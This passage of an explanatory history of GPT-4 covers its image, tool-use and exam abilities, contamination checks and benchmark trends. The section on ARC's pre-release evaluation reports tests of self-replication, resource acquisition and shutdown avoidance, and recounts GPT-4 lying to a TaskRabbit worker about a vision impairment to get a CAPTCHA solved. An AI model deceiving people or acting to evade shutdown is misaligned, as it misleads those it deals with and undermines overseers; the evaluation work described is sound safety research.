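GPT-4's technical report also included a joke explanation. OpenAI gave the model a three-panel picture from Reddit and asked it to describe each panel and say what was funny. One panel shows a smartphone with what looks like a VGA connector, the wide blue plug of an old computer monitor, in its charging port. Another shows the packaging, and the third is a close-up of the connector, which ends in a small Lightning plug that fits an iPhone. GPT-4 described the panels and explained that the humor comes from plugging a large, outdated connector into a small, modern phone.

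The joke is easy to explain once the picture has been put into words. The absurdity is explicit in "Someone is charging a phone through an enormous monitor plug", whereas the joke about dogs never mentions its subject. A model that could explain Google's jokes would probably have managed this one from a written description. GPT-4 added the step from picture to description, for which it had to identify the connector, treat the panels as views of one product, and notice the small plug in the close-up.

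This was a single example, like PaLM's, and in some ways a weaker one. GPT-4 could tell from the question that the image was funny. The picture was also on the internet already, so the training data may have included comments about it, while Google's researchers had written their own jokes to test PaLM.

Before GPT-4, Hessel and colleagues connected two models, so that one described a cartoon and the other used the description to explain the caption. The explanations were poor, and judges preferred those the same language model wrote from human descriptions about 75% of the time. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023), published eight days before GPT-4's release, joined PaLM to a network that processes images. Given worked examples of jokes about pictures and a photo of a donkey carrying a dog, a cat and a rooster, the combined model called the donkey a "rooster booster". This was a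 pun about a picture rather than an explanation of why a picture is funny. GPT-4 did what the earlier systems had done separately or badly, using one general model and no examples in the prompt.

### Jokes that models still miss

*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also used cartoons, in a stricter test called HumorBench. It has about 300 captioned cartoons, again described in words. For each one, the researchers listed one to three facts that any correct explanation must contain. If a politician in a forest tells an audience of animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote," the explanation must mention that people call politicians weasels and that this speaker is also a literal weasel. A second model, GPT-4o, then checks whether the explanation covers each fact, so the score doesn't depend on whose style the judges prefer.

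OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, covered 87.5% of the facts. Most of its strongest rivals scored about 80%. Learning to reason only from mathematics and programming problems made DeepSeek's R1-Zero much better at explaining jokes than its base model. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got worse with a thinking budget above the minimum.

o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o 43% on the 100 facts that models missed most often. These scores are low partly because the researchers chose the facts based on the same models' mistakes. But some jokes are not obscure. In one cartoon, two sharks meet, and the one with a swimmer standing on its back asks for help carrying the groceries. Only 40% of the models explained that the swimmer is the groceries. In another, a distressed elf at a laptop reads out a message from Santa that goes "way, way beyond jolly". None of the models explained that Santa is a boss making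 an advance on an employee.

GPT-4o, the checker, also passed about 15% of the explanations that a human expert judged to have missed a fact, so the true scores are probably somewhat lower. Narad and colleagues did not give the test to people, so their results don't show how close o3 came to a person who reads the magazine. The models they tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

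## Could one model handle many tasks, see images and act?

GPT-4 explained a joke about a phone charger in a picture. DeepMind had already published two models that accept image input. Flamingo, from April 2022, answered questions about images. Gato, published a month later, could also play games and move a robot arm.

### How Gato turned everything into tokens

The tokens that a model predicts can represent more than text. Reed and colleagues split text into tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. They cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and used a small network to turn each square into one item in the sequence. They represented a button press in a game as a whole number. A robot's joint movements vary continuously, so they divided the range of possible values into 1,024 steps and gave each step its own token.

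To play a game, Gato first reads a short recording of an expert playing it, which shows it what to do. It then reads the current screen and predicts the next tokens, which a program converts into a button press. The game produces a new screen, and the cycle repeats. The same network produces words when given a photograph to caption or a chat message.

Most of the game and robot recordings came from other AI systems, each of which had learned its task by trial and error. Gato learned to imitate them. Reed and colleagues scored it on a scale where 0% is the result of random actions and 100% is the expert's result. Gato reached at least half of the expert score on 450 of the 604 tasks, or about three-quarters. That threshold is fairly low. If random play earns 10 points in a game and the expert earns 1,010, Gato reaches it with 510. Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not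 as Imminent as You Might Think* criticized Gato for rarely doing as well as other systems of its time. Its chat replies were often superficial or wrong.

### Did Gato learn anything beyond its experts?

Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data: swinging up a pole on a cart, assembling parts with a simulated robot arm, collecting apples in a 3D maze, and playing the Atari game Boxing. They wanted to teach Gato these tasks by putting demonstrations in the prompt, as with GPT-3. But Gato could read only 1,024 tokens at once, too few for a useful demonstration, so they fine-tuned it instead.

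Earlier training helped when it had included closely related tasks, as it had for the pole and the robot arm. It hurt performance on Boxing, where a network that started from random parameters did better. In another test, Gato controlled a real robot arm and stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes in about half of its attempts, roughly as often as an earlier system built for that job.

*Gato's generalisation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concluded that Gato was "no more general than the collection of experts" it had copied. On this view, a script that picked the right model from several hundred experts would do much the same job. The essay also pointed out that DeepMind's DQN had learned Atari games without demonstrations in 2013, using a separate network of about a million parameters for each game. Gato had about a thousand times as many parameters as each of those networks.

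The folder comparison is a little unfair because people, not expert models, produced the text and images in Gato's training data, and some experts only work in a simulator that provides the exact position of every object. A network that copies such an expert can work from camera images alone. This makes copying useful, but it doesn't show that learning one task helped Gato with another.

Gato's developers answered that the model was too small. They had trained versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and scores rose with size. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a survey of research on robots and simulated agents, they expected much better generalization from larger models. Nando de Freitas, one of the developers, went further in a tweet reported in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*: "Solving these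 scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most things people can.)

Later work gave some support to both sides. DeepMind's *RoboCat* (2023) transferred skills between robot tasks better, partly by practicing and training on the data it generated. The agent in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) outperformed Gato in many settings, but its developers started from a model that already understood text and images. Nobody has shown that just enlarging Gato would have been enough. In March 2023, Gato was good evidence that one network could hold many skills, but not that it could learn new ones.

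### Flamingo and questions about pictures

Flamingo could learn new tasks from its prompt. A user could show it a few pictures with questions and answers, then ask a question about a new picture. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) connected an image model to a language model of 70 billion parameters. They left the parameters of both unchanged and trained only the new layers joining them, using 43 million web pages that mix text and pictures, along with captioned images and videos. The combined model had 80 billion parameters.

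With 32 examples in the prompt, Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned systems on 6 of 16 tests, although those systems had typically trained on about a thousand times as many examples. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, it scored 56.3% without example pictures and 67.6% with 32. The best fine-tuned system, trained on 444,000 examples, scored 80.2%. Flamingo could only produce text, and its developers did not connect it to anything that could act on its output.

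### Acting through language

A model that only writes text can still act if a program carries out what it writes. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser. The model wrote a command, such as a search or a link to follow, and the browser returned the resulting page as text. GPT-3 could not write commands in the right format without further training, so the researchers fine-tuned it on about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser. A second network, trained on human preferences, picked the best of 64 answers to each question. In 56% of comparisons, judges preferred these answers to those written by the people who had made the recordings.

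Ten months later, PaLM used tools without any such training. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave it a few examples in which written thoughts alternated with actions and their results. One test was ALFWorld, a text game set in a house, where a task might be to examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. PaLM could write that lamps are usually on desks, give the command to go to a desk, and read the game's description of what was there. With the best of six prompts, it completed 71% of the games, compared with 37% for a system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task.

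PaLM's average over the six prompts was lower, at 57%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's success came mainly from examples that closely resembled the test task. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could lower performance. ReAct therefore showed that a general model could operate tools, but only if someone first wrote a suitable prompt.

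SayCan used PaLM to direct a robot in an office kitchen. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, first trained the robot in short skills such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". At each step the system chose the skill with the highest score:

score = (probability that the skill is a useful next step) × (probability that the robot can do it now).

PaLM supplied the first probability from its knowledge of language, and networks trained on the robot's attempts supplied the second. If someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view, PaLM might give "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. With chances of success of 0.05 and 0.9, the scores are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. On 101 instructions in a practice kitchen, the system chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time.

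Meta, the owner of Facebook, built Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private and then move at the same time. A language model wrote Cicero's messages, and a separate planning program predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own. Cicero scored more than double the human average in 40 online games, according to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen more games with human players and found, in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), that Cicero won through strategy but had difficulty with persuasion and deception.

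### What GPT-4 brought together

GPT-4 had three relevant features: it accepted images, it could use tools when asked, and it could read longer prompts.

Like Flamingo, GPT-4 accepts text and images mixed in any order. In its release announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 77.2% on VQAv2 with no examples, about ten points above Flamingo with 32 examples. On TextVQA, where the questions are about writing in pictures, such as signs, GPT-4 scored 78.0% and Flamingo 37.9%. This was probably GPT-4's most useful advance with images, because working with documents and screenshots depends heavily on reading text.

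Image input made little difference to GPT-4's exam results. OpenAI compared versions with and without it on 34 exam scores. The version with image input did better on seven, worse on two and the same on 25, though many of the exams have few or no pictures. The public could not test image input at first, because OpenAI released only text input in March 2023.

GPT-4 also came without built-in tools. But Microsoft researchers showed in an early study that if a user described a set of commands in the prompt, GPT-4 would write them at suitable moments for another program to carry out. One of OpenAI's outside testers connected it to programs that searched scientific papers and molecules, planned chemical syntheses and checked what suppliers sold. In the system card's example, GPT-4 used them to look for purchasable compounds similar to a leukemia drug. Nobody had trained it on those programs, whereas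 WebGPT had needed thousands of recordings to learn to use one browser.

The standard GPT-4 could handle 8,192 tokens at once, and OpenAI gave some users a version that could handle 32,768, about 50 pages of text. GPT-3 could handle 2,048, but OpenAI's code-davinci-002 already accepted about 8,000 before GPT-4. A longer limit helps a model act because it has to keep track of its earlier actions and their results. Yao and colleagues found that complex tasks could need more examples than fit into PaLM's prompt, and WebGPT started each step afresh, with only a written summary of what it had done.

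| System | Accepts images | What it could act on | What it needed for a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | No | Web browser | Training on human demonstrations |
| SayCan | Only in the robot's own networks | Kitchen robot | Robot skills trained in advance |
| Flamingo | Yes | Nothing | Examples in the prompt |
| Gato | Yes | Games and a robot arm | Fine-tuning on demonstrations |
| PaLM with ReAct | No | Wikipedia search, a text game, a simulated shop | Examples in the prompt |
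| Cicero | No | Diplomacy | Not designed for other tasks |
| GPT-4 | Yes | Programs that accept text commands | Often only instructions |

Earlier models already had each of GPT-4's three features: Flamingo had flexible image input, PaLM could use tools from a prompt, and code-davinci-002 had GPT-4's standard prompt length. Gato had combined images, text and actions in one network, but needed training on each task. PaLM-E, the version of PaLM that accepts images, came closest to combining GPT-4's features. It could write plans for robots, but a separate system had to move them. None of these models matched GPT-4 at programming or mathematics.

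### GPT-4 as an autonomous agent

Before the release, OpenAI gave several versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. ARC tested whether the model could acquire money and computing power without human help, copy itself to other machines and avoid being shut down. It connected the model to a program that ran the code the model wrote, and let it reason step by step and pass subtasks to copies of itself. The tasks included sending a deceptive email to a particular person, setting up another language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

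In the best-known episode, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot. GPT-4 wrote, in reasoning the worker could not see, that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

GPT-4 did not manage the larger task. OpenAI reported that it was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. ARC published its own account three days after the release, in METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). (METR is the name ARC's evaluation team later took as an independent organization.)

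ARC tested a weaker system than the one released to the public. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version, which OpenAI described as better at solving problems and able to read longer prompts. Prompts and added software had considerably improved earlier models, so a failure in this early test could not show what the released model would do after months of work by skilled developers.

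METR continued that work over the rest of the year. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones. The researchers warned that their tests could not rule out that near-future agents might succeed, especially if developers improved the models during training.

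## How much better was GPT-4 than GPT-3.5, and can the scores be trusted?

OpenAI presented GPT-4's advance mainly through exams written for people. It gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same tests in law, medicine, school subjects and wine, without special training for any of them. In multiple-choice sections, the prompt contained a few solved examples, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. OpenAI developed this method on one set of exams, then, for most subjects, ran the models once on a separate set. Hired graders marked the formal essays.

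Most results include a percentile, the share of human test-takers who scored lower. The GPT-4 column shows scores for the version that accepts images.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for US lawyers | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT, for law school admission | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| USA Biology Olympiad semifinal, 2020 | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) |
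| GRE, for graduate school: quantitative | 147 of 170 (25th) | 163 of 170 (80th) |
| GRE: verbal | 154 of 170 (63rd) | 169 of 170 (99th) |
| GRE: writing | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 (0–7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |

AP (Advanced Placement) exams are college-level tests for American high school students.

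### What improved and what did not

On MMLU, the best earlier result was 75.2%, from Flan-PaLM, the version of PaLM that Google had trained on instructions. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so its error rate was a little over half of Flan-PaLM's and less than half of GPT-3.5's. Its lead over PaLM was smaller on WinoGrande, where the model works out which noun a pronoun refers to (87.5% against 85.1%). On DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic, GPT-4 scored 80.9 out of 100, behind a specialized system at 88.4.

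GPT-4 got the same grade as GPT-3.5 on six of the 15 AP exams. GPT-3.5 already had the top grade on three of these (art history, environmental science and psychology). The other three were world history and the two English exams, where essays count for a lot, and GPT-4 did not improve on the GRE's essays either. GPT-4 made large gains on multiple-choice questions, but these results give no sign that it wrote better essays. Each model wrote each essay only once, and one or two people graded it, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed.

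People who compared the two models' answers saw a clear but moderate improvement. OpenAI took 5,214 requests that users had sent to its models, generated one answer from each model, and asked people which was closer to what the user would have wanted. The judges, who did not know which model had written which answer, preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of the requests, so on about three in ten GPT-4 brought no visible benefit. Through post-training alone, InstructGPT's answers had been preferred to GPT-3's 85% of the time, though the requests and judges were different.

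GPT-4's exam results came almost entirely from pretraining. The base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice sections, and the post-trained model averaged 74.0%. But on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness using questions with tempting false answers, the base GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came from post-training. The post-trained GPT-4 also scored 19 points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own tests of factual accuracy.

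### Why the percentiles moved so far

The jump from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the bar exam was probably the most widely repeated fact about GPT-4. Percentiles exaggerate some gains and hide others because people's scores bunch together, so the jump doesn't show that the model became many times better.

Suppose human scores on an exam follow a bell curve with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 8 points. A model that improves from 60% to 80% moves from the 11th percentile to the 89th. A model that gains just as much, from 30% to 50%, stays below the 1st percentile. A series of models that improved by equal steps would therefore seem to make no progress for years, then overtake most people in one or two steps, then stall near the top.

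On the biology olympiad, GPT-3.5 earned 29% of the points and GPT-4 earned 58%, which moved the model past two-thirds of the contestants. A GRE section score is 130 plus 40 times the share of correct answers, so GPT-4's quantitative score of 163 means it got about 83% of the questions right, compared with about 43% for GPT-3.5. These are large gains, but they don't require a new kind of ability. Much of the effect on the percentiles comes from where GPT-3.5 started.

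### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

Most of the exams came from published past papers and practice books, so the questions may have been in GPT-4's training data. To check, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random strings of 50 characters, and searched the pretraining data for them. If any of the strings turned up, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then recalculated the score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

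The share of questions that the search flagged as contaminated was zero for the bar exam, 3% for the biology olympiad, 39% for the LSAT, 73% for AP US History and 100% for GRE writing. GPT-4 did not generally do better on the flagged questions. On the LSAT it got 64% of them right and 84% of the rest, the opposite of what memorization would produce. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature it did better on the flagged questions, getting 76% of them right and 60% of the rest. Over all the exams, removing flagged questions changed the scores little and raised them about as often as it lowered them.

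Like the search for copied wording in GPT-3's tests, the check would miss a question with the names or numbers changed. It also doesn't cover answers, so it can flag questions whose solutions may not have been in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI did not check the post-training data, which is much smaller than the pre-training data.

The best evidence that GPT-4 memorized some test problems comes from programming contests. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published by AI Snake Oil soon after the model's release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe an experiment by Horace He. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones published before 5 September and failed all those published after 12 September, although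 problems do not become much harder in a week. Its training data mostly ends in that month. When they gave GPT-4 only a problem's title, it produced a link to the problem's contest, although it had no internet access.

This undermines any claim about GPT-4's programming that relies on older contest problems, but not OpenAI's published Codeforces rating, which is based on recent contests. AI Snake Oil argues that the exams probably have the same problem, but nobody can run the same experiment on them because exam questions can't be sorted cleanly by date.

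Two other results suggest that memorization did not produce most of GPT-4's scores. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on HellaSwag questions that the test's owners keep secret, and it scored 95.3%, against 85.5% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also used a separate translation program to translate MMLU into 26 languages. In 24 of them, including Welsh, Latvian and Swahili, GPT-4 scored higher than any earlier model had in English. GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen the questions in Welsh, though facts it learned from English copies of them might carry over.

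### The bar exam percentile

The bar exam had no detected contamination, but the technical report gives no source for GPT-4's percentile on it. Eric Martínez, a doctoral candidate at MIT, re-examined the figure and put GPT-4 near the 68th percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The researchers who originally tested GPT-4 on the exam reject his conclusion.

The disagreement is about which people to compare GPT-4 with. The bar's organizers do not publish percentiles, and the 90th matches an unofficial chart based on the February exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the February exam have already failed the one in July, and they score much lower than the July candidates. Martínez worked out GPT-4's position among other groups, taking its reported score as correct:

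| Compared with | Whole exam | Essay half |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | Just under 50th | 15th |

The last two rows are rougher than the others, because Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve and estimate its width.

He also repeated the multiple-choice half, and GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost the same as the original 75.7%. But he questioned the essay score, because the lawyers who graded the essays had no official marking guide or training as bar examiners, and compared GPT-4's answers with sample good answers from Maryland. If their grades were nine points too high, GPT-4 would fall to the 31st percentile of July test-takers.

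First-time candidates seem the fairest comparison, since this group excludes people retaking the exam after failing it. Martínez estimates that GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile among them, so GPT-4's gain was about 60 percentile points instead of 80. GPT-4 almost certainly passed, because its score of 298 was well above the 270 that most states using the exam require. There is much weaker support for the headline claim that it beat nine out of ten would-be lawyers.

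A bar exam also covers only part of a lawyer's work. AI Snake Oil points out that such exams put too much weight on subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and too little on practical skills. A high score is therefore better evidence of progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 than of how either would perform in a law office.

### A new exam

University teachers write new exam questions every term, which avoids much of the contamination problem. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, the exam from their own algorithms course at the University of Tübingen. About 200 second-year students took the exam in February 2023, after GPT-4 had finished pretraining. The researchers pasted the questions into ChatGPT, copied its answers onto an exam sheet by hand, and put the sheet in with the students' exams. The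 ten graders did not know it was there.

ChatGPT scored 20.5 out of 40 on the exam, just above the pass mark of 20. After its release, GPT-4 scored 24 on the same questions, and the students averaged 23.9. It answered some harder multiple-choice questions that ChatGPT had missed and found the shortest paths through a network, but it scored zero on two of the ten exercises.

GPT-4 scored 3.5 points out of 40 higher than ChatGPT, a gain of about nine percentage points, and performed like an average student. The gain is well below those on MMLU and the biology olympiad, but Bordt and von Luxburg calculated that the relative improvement, 17%, was about typical of the exams in OpenAI's table. GPT-4's result is less reliable than ChatGPT's, because the graders knew whose answers they were marking. The questions were new, but the topics were standard, and both models' training data probably included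 many similar exercises with solutions.

GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on one of the new 2022 AMC competition exams and clearly better on the other. So GPT-4 was usually ahead on new problems, but its lead was less consistent than in the exam table.

### METR's time horizons

In March 2025 METR, which had tested GPT-4 as an autonomous agent, published a measure that covers models from GPT-2 onward. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. METR wrote 66 very short tasks for the study and took most of the rest from its earlier collections.

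A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model should have a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it does not measure how long the model itself works. Identifying which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for a computer to run) takes a person three seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

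To calculate the horizon, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. If β is 1, a model succeeds a third of the time on tasks twice as long as its horizon and two-thirds of the time on tasks half as long as its horizon.

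The page *AI Doubling Rate* reproduces the estimates for the older models. METR (2026) later revised the GPT-4 estimate, using a larger set of tasks and new testing software.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36.3 seconds |
| GPT-4, first estimate | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes (range 2.5 to 10.3) |
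| GPT-4, revised estimate | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (range 1.6 to 6.9) |

A task of a few minutes can be a small piece of real work, such as writing a 20- or 30-line program to process a short data file. The METR researcher David Rein gave this example in Daniel Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, and placed such tasks at roughly GPT-4's level. But 80% time horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% ones, so users could expect GPT-4 to succeed four times out of five only on tasks of about a minute or less. In a sample of 31 failed attempts by a later version of GPT-4, the most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed, which occurred in 12 of them.

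GPT-4 lies close to the long-run trend on this measure, and its jump from GPT-3.5 looked large partly because GPT-3.5 had fallen below that trend. The best models' horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, the horizon should have grown tenfold from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, but it grew only fourfold. In the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the trend implied 3.6-fold growth, but the horizon grew about ninefold by the first estimate and sixfold by the revised one. Over the whole period from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the trend predicts 37-fold growth, and the estimates give 36-fold or, with the revision, 24-fold.

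These comparisons are rough. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested models that OpenAI described as equivalent. METR did not revise the figures for either model, so the 24-fold growth compares a new estimate with an old one. The tasks that take under a minute also come from a different collection than the longer ones, and success rates jump at the one-minute boundary. GPT-3.5's horizon is below that boundary and GPT-4's is above it, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the change of tasks. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the overall slope than in the figure for any single model.

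### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.2. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo released three months later scores 113.0, so the original GPT-3.5 may have been further behind. The two scores' uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

Models without special training in reasoning gained about six points a year after GPT-4. At that pace, the 13-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 equals about two years of progress, although GPT-4 came out only a year after GPT-3.5. The first model to pass GPT-4 on the index was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, by only 0.3 points.

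On this index GPT-4 scores about three points above the trend line, well within the normal scatter. But Epoch AI fitted the line to the leading models from GPT-4 onward, so it can't show whether GPT-4 departed from the earlier trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) extends the data back to March 2022 with a result for GPT-3.5. It reports an acceleration when reasoning models appeared in late 2024, but no separate break at GPT-4. Such a break would have been very hard to detect, because GPT-3.5 is the only leading model before GPT-4 in the data.

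## Which of GPT-4's abilities were new in kind?

Benchmark scores show how much better GPT-4 was at tasks that researchers already knew how to grade, but some of the people it impressed most thought these tests missed what was new about it. Their best-known argument is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft, an early study cited in the Future of Life Institute's letter. Bubeck and colleagues argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of AGI and that it signaled "a true paradigm shift" (quoted in The Decoder).

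### The case for novelty

The Microsoft researchers worked with a text-only version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was still developing. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the study, said on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) that he distrusted benchmarks because their questions might have been in GPT-4's training data and because he thought the existing tests were too easy. The makers of BIG-bench, for example, had hidden a code in its files to reveal whether a model had trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. For several months, the researchers instead asked the model creative questions that they believed had no answers online, and compared some of its responses with ChatGPT's.

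Bubeck was convinced when he asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical papers, and it wrote a program that produced an abstract but recognizable one. He doubted that anyone had put a TikZ unicorn online. The researchers also deleted the lines of code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to make the picture a unicorn again, and it did, according to a New York Times story that Deccan Herald ran as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. To do that, the model had to identify the head from the code.

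GPT-4 could also use tools it knew only from a description, even ones Bubeck had just invented. But when the researchers supplied commands that did the reverse of what such commands normally do, GPT-4 used them as if they worked normally.

In other demonstrations, GPT-4 combined subjects that rarely appear together. It proved in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and it wrote a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron's campaign for US president. It was also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows and resting the laptop on top.

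Bubeck believed that GPT-4 could infer other people's beliefs so well that he could not tell its ability from an adult's. He had told the model about an argument with his wife and learned something from its answer.

The researchers also found that GPT-4 was bad at planning. When asked which digit to change in 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 to reach a particular new total, it guessed instead of trying the options, then tried to justify its wrong answer.

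*Sparks* makes a more modest claim about novelty than its title suggests. In the abstract, Bubeck and colleagues put GPT-4 in a "new cohort" of models, including ChatGPT and PaLM, with more general intelligence than earlier AI. On the podcast, Bubeck's example of an ability that appears suddenly as models grow was explaining jokes, which a Google model with about 500 billion parameters could do. The abstract's stronger claim is that GPT-4 handled hard tasks in many fields "without needing any special prompting", which is mostly a claim that the combination of abilities was new.

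### What the critics said

Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that the study was an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He pointed out that the researchers called their own approach subjective and informal. Outside researchers could not repeat the work because it used an early version of GPT-4 without the later safety training, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful.

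The scientist and author Gary Marcus thought GPT-4's strengths and weaknesses were "qualitatively the same as before". It still made up facts and couldn't plan complex tasks. He also objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither the model's design nor its training data. Without the data, nobody can tell whether an impressive answer is original. Marcus added that OpenAI had begun to train on users' experiments, so even a newly invented question might soon be in the training data.

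Informal probing also led Bubeck to overstate some results. He called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding" in the same month that OpenAI ranked it below the 5th percentile of human contestants on Codeforces. He had good reason to be impressed, because the model did very well on practice questions for job interviews, but it did much worse on a few weeks of new contest problems.

The lack of trials matters less for showing that GPT-4 had an ability than for showing that the ability was new. One good drawing of a unicorn is enough to show that GPT-4 can draw one, but showing that this was new also requires evidence about earlier systems. For that, *Sparks* relied mainly on ChatGPT's answers to ordinary prompts. GPT-3's successors had seemed unable to do grade-school mathematics until they were asked to think step by step, and Codex solved most of HumanEval only when it had 100 attempts at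 each problem. A bad answer from ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that no model of 2022 could have given a good one.

### Belief reading under controlled tests

Outside researchers have since tested belief reading with controls and many more questions, so it is a good check on first impressions. Belief reading is part of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to track what others think and want. They often test children for it with false-belief tasks. In one, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. The child must say what Sam thinks the bag contains. The right answer is chocolate, even though the child knows it holds popcorn.

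*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested successive OpenAI models on 40 theory-of-mind tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 90% of them and GPT-4 solved 95%. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have appeared as a by-product of better language skills.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made eight small changes to two of Kosinski's stories, and GPT-3.5 failed all eight. When the bag was transparent, the model gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it was full of chocolate. It gave 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box and also leaves. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark would return thinking the cat was in the basket. The changed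 story includes a statement that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which might confuse a person too. An accidental extra space before one sentence changed one of the model's answers.

Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average. A machine that answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorized a table, and nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to knowing multiplication. Similarly, a model trained on many stories about false beliefs may have learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

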